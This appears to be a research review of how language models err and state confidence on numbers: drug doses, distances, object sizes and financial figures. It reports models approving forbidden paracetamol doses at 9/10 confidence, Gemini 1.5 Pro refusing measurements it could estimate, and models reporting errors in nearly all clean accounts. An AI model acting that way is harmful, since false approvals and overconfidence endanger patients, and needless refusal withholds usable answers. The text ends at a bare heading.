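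In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled the false parts of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They found that 36.2% of numbers were false, compared with 33.6% of nouns, 30.9% of proper nouns and 28.9% of adjectives. The rate for numbers was only about three to five percentage points higher than the rates for nouns and proper nouns. Only 13.4% of people's names were false, but they are a poor comparison because the prompt had already supplied the name of each biography's subject.

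Some of that may be due to where numbers appear in a sentence. The error rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence and 36% in the last six, so if numbers tend to come late, they would have more errors regardless of their type.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty scores could identify the false parts. They did not have ChatGPT's own probabilities, so they used 17 other models to compute how likely each word of the biographies was. With Llama 3 8B, word likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.57, while Focus, a method that concentrates on informative words and carries uncertainty forward from earlier ones, reached 0.78. Focus flagged numbers much as it flagged nouns and names, with many false alarms and relatively few missed errors. This is slight evidence that numbers are not a special case, although the scores measure one model's uncertainty about another's text.

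Comparing stated confidence across question types doesn't reveal a particular problem with numbers either. *ConfidenceBench* has 50 multiple-choice questions in each of four categories. Nearly all of the 15 models tested were accurate and well calibrated on the mathematics questions, which ask for calculations such as those involving square roots. The worst-calibrated model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on questions about physical situations and about the exact words of well-known books. So models can be well calibrated about numbers they can calculate, at least when given four options, but this is little evidence about their calibration on numbers they have to recall.

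*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and predictions of dates. Dates resemble quantities in that an answer can be nearly right. All six models were overconfident on both the dates and the yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on the multiple-choice questions.

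Neither the dates nor the yes-or-no questions give a reliable measure of overconfidence. The study gave each date answer a score instead of marking it right or wrong, so more lenient scoring would have reduced the measured overconfidence. On the yes-or-no questions, several models strongly tended to answer "no", which may have caused some of the apparent overconfidence. GPT-4o got 19% of the original questions right and 77% of the altered versions.

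### Invented figures in long answers

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, split long answers from Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 into individual facts and estimated the confidence of each. Confidence varied widely within a single answer, and the confidence for the whole answer tended to match that of its most certain fact. A familiar name could therefore give an answer high overall confidence even if the model was unsure of the figure next to it.

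In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and quantities as a model writes them. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the training examples using web search. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly modified the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71.

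An error may occupy only a small part of a phrase. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be false, so the training rewarded a probe for giving a high score to at least one token in a false phrase. Figures such as doses and prices pose the same problem, because one digit can be wrong when the others are right.

These results depend on imperfect labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the probes' scores are calibrated.

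Asking a model to find false figures is less reliable. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in factual texts, some as small as changing 29 weeks to 28. Half of the test texts were unaltered, and "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84% on Chinese and English texts, but most of the 14 models scored between 50% and 70%. These scores cover swapped names and invented details as well as altered numbers.

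Automatic checks can also miss figures because of how the figures are written. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) notes that a search for amounts marked with a currency will find an invented "USD 1.3 billion" but not an invented "3.3 billion", and that such a check could underestimate the rate of invented figures by a factor of ten.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could run a matched test by asking a model for several kinds of facts about the same subjects. For example, they could ask for the designer, nearest city and length in metres of each of 1,000 bridges, without giving multiple-choice options. For the length, they would ask, "How likely is it that your figure is within 5%?", then repeat the test with margins of 1% and 10%.

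They would then match the questions for difficulty, using other models' accuracy. Matching on the tested model's own answers would be worse, because some questions would look easy or hard just by chance. Within each level of difficulty, they would compare AUROC, the Brier score and the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

A second version would turn every question into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the bridge longer than 500 metres?" or "Did this engineer design it?", with equal numbers of yes and no answers. Guessing would then be equally easy for numbers and names. If confidence were less informative for numbers in both versions and with every band, the type of answer would be the likely cause. If the difference appeared only in the open-ended version, the problem would more likely be producing an exact figure than judging a quantity.

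A first attempt using SimpleQA would take less work. It has about 660 questions with numeric answers and 1,040 whose answer is a person. If accuracy were around 50%, the measured difference in overconfidence between the two groups would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is small enough to detect a large difference, though matching the questions for difficulty would leave fewer of them and widen the margin.

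### What exact figures and hedges tell a reader

In ordinary conversation, users rarely see a confidence percentage or a token probability, so they have to judge a model's uncertainty from the digits and the words around them. Suppose a model's uncertainty about a town's population is a bell curve centred on 48,317 with a standard deviation of 2,000. Each way of rounding the estimate implies a different range, by the convention that a figure is accurate to within half the unit it is rounded to.

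| Printed figure | Implied range | Probability that the range is right |
|---|---|---|
| 48,317 | 48,316.5 to 48,317.5 | 0.02% |
| 48,000 | 47,500 to 48,500 | 20% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 to 55,000 | 95% |

If a model's best single guess is 48,317, stating only that number is false precision, because a reader who takes it as exact will almost always be wrong. Rounding it to 50,000 signals the uncertainty but moves the estimate away from the most likely value, and a reader can't tell how far it was rounded. Stating "between 45,000 and 51,600, with 90% probability" avoids both problems.

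No study appears to have measured how often language models write "about" or give a range unprompted, or whether they do so more often for figures that turn out to be wrong. "About" is also a weak signal, because readers can't tell from it whether the error might be 1% or 50%.

Common tests also give models no credit for hedging. SimpleQA marks an answer as incorrect if it contradicts the true one, even if it includes a hedge such as "not totally sure". A model can avoid the risk of an error only by not answering. GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unanswered and got 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% unanswered and got 36.1% wrong.

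The interface that displays a model's answer can signal uncertainty about a number, instead of leaving this to the model's wording. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes marking a number as verified only if a program can match it to a record in a database. Numbers without the mark stay visible, so readers can see that they are unverified. The mark shows only that the number matches the record, which may itself be wrong.

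Models may express doubt better in words than with a numeric rating. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it chose a number on a scale, where it nearly always picked the top value. Training can remove most of this difference. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to express their uncertainty in either form and scored how faithfully they did so. On three sets of factual questions, the scores were 0.76 to 0.78 for words and 0.78 to 0.81 for numbers.

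However, a hedge helps only if the reader and the model assign similar probabilities to it. Petridis and Pelechrinis compared the probabilities their models assigned to such expressions with averages from 20 studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order and agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", to which models assigned about 51% and people 37%. Models also assign higher probabilities to "unlikely" than people do, so someone who reads that a dose is "unlikely to cause side effects" may infer a smaller risk than the model's estimate.

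Petridis and Pelechrinis also tested whether models use such words consistently. They gave each model a probability, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what probability that word stood for. The average difference between the two probabilities was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Always answering 50% would give an average difference of about 25 points, and four small models did worse, including GPT-5.4 nano at 26.8. When one of these four models calls a figure "probably" right, readers can infer very little from the word about the probability it stands for.

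## Errors and confidence in medication doses

A drug's label sets limits, so researchers can mark a dose as allowed or forbidden without choosing a tolerance band. The most worrying mistake is a false approval, in which a model tells a user they may take a dose that the label forbids. Error rates depend largely on the question. Some models do well when the question gives every figure and needs only arithmetic, but much worse when they have to work out which limits apply or notice that a fact is missing.

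### Calculations with all the figures supplied

Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, compared three models with 101 nurses who work with children and newborns. All answered the same nine questions in mid-2024. In one, a doctor orders 10 mg per kilogram of the painkiller dipyrone for a 10 kg child, and the 50 mL bottle contains 1.25 g per 5 mL. The child needs 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 mL. The size of the bottle is irrelevant, but anyone who takes 1.25 g to be the content of the whole bottle will calculate 4 mL, a tenfold overdose.

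GPT-4o and a Claude model (listed in the paper as both 3.0 and 3.5) answered all nine questions correctly. The nurses averaged 93.1%, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B got six right.

Llama gave wrong answers to questions 2, 3 and 4, which 91%, 98% and 93% of the nurses answered correctly. It correctly answered questions 5 and 8, on which the nurses did worst, with 83% and 85% correct. A nurse who checked Llama's answers only when the calculation looked difficult would have missed its errors. Levin and colleagues call all of these errors "reduction errors", which may mean that the doses were too low. They scored answers only as right or wrong, so the results don't show how far off the doses were.

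Nine questions are too few to establish that a model is safe. A model that gets 90% of such calculations right has a 39% chance of a perfect score on nine. The statistical analysis has 356 participants, apparently because it includes many repeated runs of each model. Those repeats don't show how a model would do on other questions. The study measured accuracy and speed but not confidence.

### Deciding whether someone may take another dose

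In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) built DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about adults taking acetaminophen or ibuprofen without a prescription. They took 145 questions from Reddit and 77 from existing medical datasets, and wrote the other 8. MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical calculations, requires a figure, but DoseBench requires a verdict, which is what people taking painkillers at home often need. The correct answer is "yes" for 74 questions, "no" for 114 and "ambiguous" for 42. A question is ambiguous if a missing fact could change the answer or if answering it requires clinical judgement.

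Two people labelled the questions separately, using US drug labels, and agreed on 222 of them. They checked the size of the dose, the time since the last one, the total over 24 hours and the label's warnings. If d is the proposed dose, T is the time of taking it and dᵢ are the doses taken in the previous 24 hours, the three numeric conditions are

d ≤ single-dose limit,

T − time of last dose ≥ minimum interval,

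d + Σᵢ dᵢ ≤ 24-hour limit.

Extra Strength Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen, is limited to 1,000 mg per dose, one dose every 6 hours, and 3,000 mg in 24 hours. Suppose someone takes 1,000 mg at 8 am, 2 pm and 8 pm and wants another 1,000 mg at 2 am. The dose is small enough and six hours have passed, but it would bring the 24-hour total to 4,000 mg. They have to wait until 8 am, when the first dose drops out of the 24-hour window. A model that restarts the count at midnight would wrongly approve the 2 am dose.

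The limits also depend on the product. The limit for Regular Strength Tylenol is 650 mg every 4 to 6 hours, up to 3,250 mg in 24 hours. The general ceiling for acetaminophen is 4,000 mg a day, but a product's lower limit still applies.

Kousar and colleagues put each question to eight models five times. Each time, the model gave a one- or two-sentence explanation, a decision and a confidence from 1 to 10. The most common of the five decisions counted as the model's answer, and ties counted as wrong. In the table, the false approval rate is the share of the 114 forbidden doses that a model approved, and consistency is the average share of the five runs that gave the most common decision.

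| Model | Accuracy | False approval rate | Ambiguous questions recognised | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 82.9% |
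| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% | 80.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 85.1% |

Always answering "no" would score 49.6%. Only GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-32B had 95% confidence intervals that lay entirely above that figure.

These models are weaker than the best ones available in 2026. The five open models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. The two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra, ran with reasoning switched off. The results are therefore poor evidence of how a leading model would do if it could work through the doses and times before answering.

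### The approval of 2,000 mg twice a day

One question from Reddit was whether it is safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini answered yes and gave its confidence as 9 out of 10. It explained that the maximum is typically 4,000 mg a day, so two doses of 2,000 mg are within safe limits.

The sum is correct, and 4,000 mg is the general daily ceiling. But each dose is twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg, and GPT-4o-mini didn't check that limit. The question's wording may have contributed to the error, because the user had written "4000mg a day".

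When asked in another question about taking 1,500 mg at once, GPT-4o-mini answered no and explained that a single dose is typically 1,000 mg. Its stated confidence was again 9 out of 10. The model applied the correct single-dose limit here but not when the question also gave a daily total, so the false approval doesn't seem to come from a gap in its knowledge.

Errors of this kind are hard to catch by checking figures, because the answer contains no arithmetic mistake, wrong unit or misplaced decimal point. A program that compared each number with a reference would find nothing wrong.

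Simple software did even worse than the models. Kousar and colleagues wrote a program that searches a question for drug names, doses and times and then applies the label's rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. It mostly failed to extract the times, which people describe in too many ways. It also checked only the interval between doses and the 24-hour total, so it had no rule against a single dose of 2,000 mg.

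### Different errors behind the same accuracy

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra are almost equally accurate, at 54.3% and 54.8%. They also rejected nearly the same number of the 114 forbidden doses, but their answers to the rest were very different.

| Answer to a forbidden dose | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|
| No | 56 | 55 |
| Yes | 55 | 17 |
| Ambiguous, or a tie | 3 | 42 |

A model that approves a forbidden dose gives the user a reason to take it. Calling the dose ambiguous is also an error, but it may lead the user to check the label or ask a pharmacist. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so a dosing test needs to report false approvals separately.

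The false approval rate also has a weakness, because a model can lower it by answering "ambiguous" more often. A model that always gave that answer would never approve a forbidden dose, but its accuracy would be 18%. GPT-5.6-terra tended to answer this way, and it approved only 51% of the doses that the rules allow. Qwen2.5-14B had almost the same false approval rate, but it rejected 72% of the forbidden doses outright and was so restrictive that it approved only 22% of the allowed ones.

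Larger models weren't reliably safer. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, the false approval rate fell from 28.9% to 14.0% and then rose to 24.6%. The largest was the worst of the three at recognising ambiguous questions.

Most of the models had trouble with questions where the main difficulty was missing information. Average accuracy on these questions was 43.4%, the lowest of the six categories, and individual models ranged from 19.4% to 77.8%. There were only 36 such questions, so the exact ranking of the categories is uncertain.

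### The effect of a checklist and of drug facts

Kousar and colleagues repeated the test with additions to the prompt. One was a checklist of things for the model to consider, including the drug's strength, the proposed and earlier doses, the elapsed time, the 24-hour total and any missing information, but no facts about the drugs. Another was a sheet of dosing limits and warnings, a form of open-book prompting. The trade-off is clearest in GPT-5.4-mini.

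| Prompt | Accuracy | False approval rate | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| With checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| With drug facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| With both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% |

The checklist eliminated this model's false approvals but greatly reduced its accuracy. The model recognised 40 of the 42 ambiguous questions but correctly answered only 31 of the 188 that had a clear answer.

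The checklist is an improvement only if one false approval does at least as much harm as about four other errors. With the question alone, GPT-5.4-mini made 26 false approvals and 61 other errors. With the checklist, it made 159 other errors. A false approval of an acetaminophen overdose may well be that harmful, but a tool that rarely gives a usable answer could also drive people to a worse source.

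All eight models made fewer false approvals with the checklist, with a median fall of 9.2 percentage points. The size of the fall varied widely. Mistral-7B approved 68 forbidden doses instead of 69, and GPT-4o-mini approved 53 instead of 55. All eight also became better at recognising ambiguous questions. Accuracy fell in four models and rose in the other four. Qwen2.5-32B gained five points of accuracy while its false approval rate dropped from 24.6% to 14.9%.

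Supplying the drug facts raised accuracy in all eight models, by a median of 3.7 points, but reduced false approvals in only three. False approvals rose in three others and stayed the same in two. Six models became worse at detecting that information was missing. Qwen2.5-7B identified 14 of the 42 ambiguous questions without the drug facts, but only one with them.

A likely reason is that the sheet gives a model enough material for a definite answer, even when the question leaves out something the rule needs. One user asked about taking another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg hadn't worked well enough. The sheet gives the minimum interval, but the question doesn't mention when the user took the first dose. (The "ambiguous" label is open to argument here, since the two amounts together make one ordinary dose of 1,000 mg.)

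Even with the facts in the prompt, the best model, GPT-5.6-terra, answered only 67.0% of the questions correctly, so missing knowledge of the limits can't account for most of its errors. The checklist and the sheet together reduced false approvals in seven models and raised accuracy in seven, but five models were still worse at recognising ambiguous questions than with no additions.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

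A user would learn little from the models' stated confidence about which of these decisions to trust. The table shows the ratings of 1 to 10 as percentages.

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87.2% | 77.9% | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.7% | 66.4% | 0.237 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.9% | 84.5% | 0.292 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 58.3% | 0.313 |
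| Llama-3-8B | 81.9% | 80.7% | 0.325 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.4% | 86.0% | 0.332 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 92.1% | 86.4% | 0.346 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 82.6% | 0.405 |

Similar calibration errors can come from different faults. GPT-5.6-terra had an average confidence of about 90% and was right about 55% of the time. That gap of 35 points accounts for essentially all of its expected calibration error, so lowering every rating by the same amount would help a great deal. Qwen2.5-7B had an average confidence of about 59%, only some six points above its accuracy, yet its calibration error was 0.313. It must have been far too confident in some answers and far too unsure in others, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the average. Lowering all its ratings would barely help. (These comparisons are approximate, because the confidence figures come from single responses and the accuracy figures from the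 most common of five.)

Kousar and colleagues also measured token probabilities in the five open models, prompting separately for only the letter of the decision. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.331 to 0.450 and was higher than for stated confidence in all five. Bentegeac and colleagues had found token probabilities more useful on medical exam questions, but they measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On DoseBench, the average gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was larger for token probabilities in three models and smaller in the other two.

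Agreement between repeated answers could also be badly misleading on these questions. Consistency ranged from 80.5% to 93.6%, 25 to 40 points above accuracy. The size of that gap isn't informative in itself, because a model that chose among the three answers at random would have a gap of 35 points. Its consistency would average 56%, and its accuracy would be 21% because ties count as wrong.

The stronger evidence is that models repeated their wrong answers. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent model and got 104 of the 230 questions wrong. On average, only 6.4% of its runs on a question departed from the most common decision. Even if all of these departures were on the 104 questions it got wrong, it would still have given its most common decision in about 86% of runs on those questions. Someone who asked five times and trusted a unanimous answer would have accepted many of its errors. In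 Levin and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B also apparently failed the same three questions in every run.

### Potassium replacement

In a hospital, the correct dose can depend on much more than the limits on a drug's label. *Don't stop the heart* studies potassium dosing for patients whose blood potassium is too low, where even small errors can cause a fatal heart rhythm. MedAgentBench, an existing benchmark for medical agents, tests potassium dosing with a single rule. The researchers considered this too simple, so they had a panel of clinicians write a set of dosing principles and 20 more realistic cases.

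GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered each case three times with the principles in the prompt and three times without. It had to recommend a target potassium level, a dose, a route, a schedule for blood tests and any other treatment needed at the same time. It also rated its confidence and the complexity of the case.

The model's accuracy averaged 45% without the guide's principles and 65% with them, and its errors fell from 165 to 104, a drop of a little over a third. These figures are consistent with 300 graded recommendations in each condition, five for each of 60 responses. The dose and the additional treatments had the highest error rates in both conditions. The potential for harm was also considerable in both, although the errors were less severe with the guide.

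GPT-5-Chat rated its confidence as high in every response, so readers could not use the ratings to identify the wrong ones. If "high" means 90%, the model was overconfident by 45 percentage points without the guide and 25 with it. Its confidence was high even for the cases it rated as highly complex, which made up 76% of cases without the guide and 80% with it.

Clinicians don't fully agree on the correct answers. When 54 clinicians from outside the panel reviewed the cases, they agreed highly or somewhat with the recommended management 66.8% of the time. Some of the model's "errors" may therefore be choices that a competent doctor would defend. This matters most for the 45% result, because without the guide the model had no information about the panel's preferences. It matters less for the 65% result, because the model was given the principles and its answers still differed from the panel's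 about a third of the time.

The 66.8% is how often the surveyed clinicians agreed with the panel's plan for a case, while the model's 65% is how often its recommendations matched the panel's. The 66.8% can't be used as a human score to compare with the model's, because no clinician in the survey took the test the model took.

The answers in DoseBench are much more certain than those for the potassium cases, because its annotators applied written limits and agreed on 96.5% of the questions. But those limits assume an otherwise healthy adult unless the question gives more detail. A "yes" in DoseBench means that a dose follows the rules, though it could still be unsafe for a particular patient. The potassium cases address the harder problem of whether a dose is safe for a particular patient.

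### Commercial tools for clinicians

Many doctors now look up doses in AI products made for medicine, such as OpenEvidence, a search and decision-support tool. Its maker says that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined its medication advice. According to the UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing miscarriage, it summarized research that didn't apply.

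In the miscarriage answer, as when Kousar and colleagues supplied drug facts, having a source didn't ensure that the tool used it correctly. Individual examples like these show that a widely used product can make serious errors, but not how often it does. Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools alongside other resources.

Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports on research by Doximity, a company that sells AI software to hospitals. In the company's own research, its new dose verification tool outperformed general-purpose models, which the company described as full of errors.

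Doximity has a commercial interest in that result. Landi (2026), in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*, reports that more than 190 organizations had bought its AI suite, up from 165 a quarter earlier. She describes clinical reliability as a major part of how Doximity competes, and gives the launch of DoseCheck, presumably the tool in the comparison, as an example. The claim could still be true, since a product built to verify doses ought to do it better than a general chatbot. But the size of any advantage would depend on who wrote the questions, which versions of the rival models were tested, whether those models could search for drug information, and who judged the answers.

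In July 2026, researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network released NOHARM, an independent benchmark of 1,100 real clinical cases with about 13,000 annotations by physicians. Fortune (2026) reports that Doximity's assistant came first, ahead of systems including OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenEvidence contested Doximity's score, and its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said that a rigorous study would not allow re-tests. NOHARM measures the potential harm of answers to clinical cases, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a product gets doses right.

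## Errors and confidence in distances, sizes and amounts of money

Outside medicine, researchers have often measured how accurately models state quantities, but rarely how confident the models are. Nobody appears to have tested whether models are calibrated on distances they recall or sizes they judge from images. One study measured a form of confidence for figures calculated from company reports and found that models often give the same wrong answer every time.

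### Distances between places

To state how far apart two cities are, a model needs either a memorized distance or both positions and a way to calculate. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, tested calculation and recall separately on 14 models. In the calculation test, the prompt gave both pairs of coordinates, and the correct answer came from the haversine formula for the shortest path over a sphere:

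d = 2R arcsin √(sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2)),

where R is the Earth's radius, φ is latitude and λ is longitude. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini scored 99.9%, and GPT-4.1 scored 99.1%. The paper defines such scores as 100% minus the average percentage error, although it also lists a tolerance of 5% or 5 km for this task.

Models did far worse at recall. Given a city's name and latitude, they stated its longitude to within 0.1 degrees (at most about 11 km) only 8.3% of the time on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 12.4% of the time. The cities could have as few as 15,000 inhabitants, so models would probably do better on capitals.

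Recall also varied by region. Models could name the city at a given pair of coordinates 14.7% of the time in North America, 11.0% in Western Europe, 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Scores for calculating distances varied much less, from 74.6% to 83.3%. *Big City Bias* (2024) found a similar pattern in GPT-4's salary estimates, which were off by 13.2% in the ten largest metropolitan areas and 23.4% in the ten smallest.

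An error in a city's position causes a larger percentage error in short distances than in long ones. In *Coordinates from Context* (2025), the coordinates that models recalled were off by more than 200 km on average. An error of 200 km in one city's position can change a distance of 10,000 km by at most 2%, but a distance of 300 km by up to 67%.

*Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) asked a model for the distances between cities. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the true distances, so it mostly ranked them well. The figures could still be wrong, because a model that doubled every distance would have a correlation of 1. The paper also rebuilt a map from the stated distances, which placed the cities 347 km from their true positions on average. The method may explain much of this error, since it gave an error of 190 km even with the true distances.

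None of these studies reports how confident the models were. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It repeatedly asked models for the coordinates of one landmark to six decimal places, a precision of about 11 cm. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers had a standard deviation of under 20 m in each direction, but they centred on a point about 316 m too far north. Another model's answers varied much more, by 153 m from north to south, but its overall error was smaller, at 268 m. For this landmark, agreement between answers was a poor guide to accuracy. A single landmark can't establish calibration, which remains unknown for recalled distances and coordinates.

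### How benchmarks score a size or distance judged by eye

VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Thinking in Space*, has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces. One asks how many metres separate a keyboard from a TV. For numeric answers, the benchmark uses mean relative accuracy (MRA):

MRA = (1/10) Σ_θ 1{|ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ}, for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95,

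where ŷ is the model's answer and y is the true value. In effect, it applies ten tolerance bands, from 50% down to 5%, and counts how many the answer satisfies. An error of 12% satisfies eight of them and scores 0.8. An error of 50% or more scores zero.

Q-Spatial Bench, from Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning*, has 271 questions about photographs. It uses the ratio between the answer and the truth:

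δ = max(ŷ / y, y / ŷ).

An answer counts as correct if δ is at most 2. The paper also reports a stricter limit of 1.25.

In an example from *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025), GPT-5 estimated the longest side of a rubbish bin at 25 cm, when it was 40 cm. The error is 37.5%, so the answer gets an MRA of 0.3, while Q-Spatial Bench would count it as correct because it is off by a factor of only 1.6. An answer of 64 cm would be off by the same factor, but its error would be 60% and its MRA zero. MRA therefore penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. Both measures score a threefold error the same as a hundredfold one.

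### Models and people on the same videos

People average 79% across the eight VSI-Bench tasks, but they do much worse on measurements. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the human scores for each task and reports that GPT-5 had reached human level on measurements.

*ReVSI* (2026) tested newer models on VSI-Bench and on a corrected benchmark. The researchers found wrong object sizes and room areas in the original, so they remeasured the objects, redrew the room boundaries by hand and wrote new questions. The table gives MRA as a percentage. "Most common answer" is the score for giving the same answer to every question of that type.

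| Answers from | Distance, original | Distance, corrected | Object size, original | Object size, corrected | Room size, original | Room size, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.0 | – | 60.4 | – | 45.9 | – |
| Most common answer | 32.0 | 40.1 | 29.9 | 17.4 | 33.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 64.6 | 73.9 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3 | 54.7 | 73.0 | 79.3 | 47.4 | 51.9 |
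| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.0 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 55.8 |

All three models beat people on object and room sizes, but only Qwen3-VL-32B beat them on distance. GPT-5.2 did only slightly better on distance than it would have by always giving the most common answer. The human scores are based on 50 questions per task and on the original measurements, some of which were wrong, so small differences between model and human scores mean little.

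Distance scores rose on the corrected benchmark, although its questions were meant to be harder. The researchers attribute the rise to the relative scoring, which allows larger errors in metres at longer distances. They had removed distances below 1 m and added longer ones.

A good score on object size doesn't prove that a model measured anything. When the researchers replaced the videos with black frames, InternVL3.5-38B still scored 48.6, compared with 70.2 on the real videos, evidently by guessing from the usual sizes of such objects. Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 68.6 to 0.3.

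The newest models still have trouble with exact distances. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it is within 10% or 0.1 m, whichever is larger. GPT-6 Astra got 27.4% of distances right, GPT-5 got 17.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score shown, 33.3%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 84 questions, in which case Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-6 Astra would be only five answers and could be chance. GPT-6 Astra got 92.8% of the questions about relative position right.

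*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that the average relative error in depth estimates was about 10% for GPT-6 Astra, 14% for Claude Fable and 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. The samples were very small, at about a dozen cases.

### What these tests do with doubt

Spatial benchmarks often discourage models from expressing uncertainty. Q-Spatial Bench counted refusals as errors, and Gemini 1.5 Pro almost always declined to give a measurement, so its success rate was below 1%, compared with about 65% for GPT-4o. A prompt that told the model to compare the target with a familiar object raised Gemini's rate by more than 40 percentage points, so it could often have given a good enough estimate when it declined. Cai and colleagues instructed models never to refuse, even when uncertain.

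GPT-4o's written reasoning gave some indication of which estimates to trust. When the model used a reference object unprompted, such as a kitchen counter of standard height, 83% of its answers were within a factor of two, compared with 64% when it didn't. Liao and colleagues estimate that using a reference object multiplied the odds of success by 2.7, after allowing for the true distance and the set of photographs.

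*Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) studied confidence, but for relations such as left and right. It checked a model's answers against the positions of detected objects and combined the result with token probabilities. None of the benchmarks above reports confidence in a measurement, so it is unknown how well calibrated models are when they judge distances and sizes from images.

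### Altered figures in company accounts

Questions about company documents usually have an exact answer, because the figure is in the document or can be calculated from others that are. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models can detect an altered figure. It takes the accounts of 43 large US companies and changes one number by 0.5% to 20% in most cases.

| Error type | Example of the change |
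|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Items no longer add up to their subtotal |
| Cross-statement | Year-end cash differs between the cash flow statement and the balance sheet |
| Year-over-year | Last year's closing balance differs from this year's opening balance |
| Magnitude | A single value changes by a set percentage |

The main test gave models 62 altered sets of accounts and 43 clean ones. Nine of the 14 complete model runs reported errors in 95% to 100% of the clean accounts, so their warnings were almost no help in telling altered accounts from clean ones. The prompt probably contributed, because it listed simplified sums to check. Real accounts often leave out some of the items behind a subtotal, so a correct total can look wrong.

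One run caught all 62 alterations with no false alarms. But some altered figures were recognizable by their format, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. After rounding removed this clue, the model caught 79%. Panda describes false alarms as a calibration problem, but the test did not measure confidence as a probability. The models gave only a verdict, a location and an explanation.

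### Wrong and invented figures in answers and summaries

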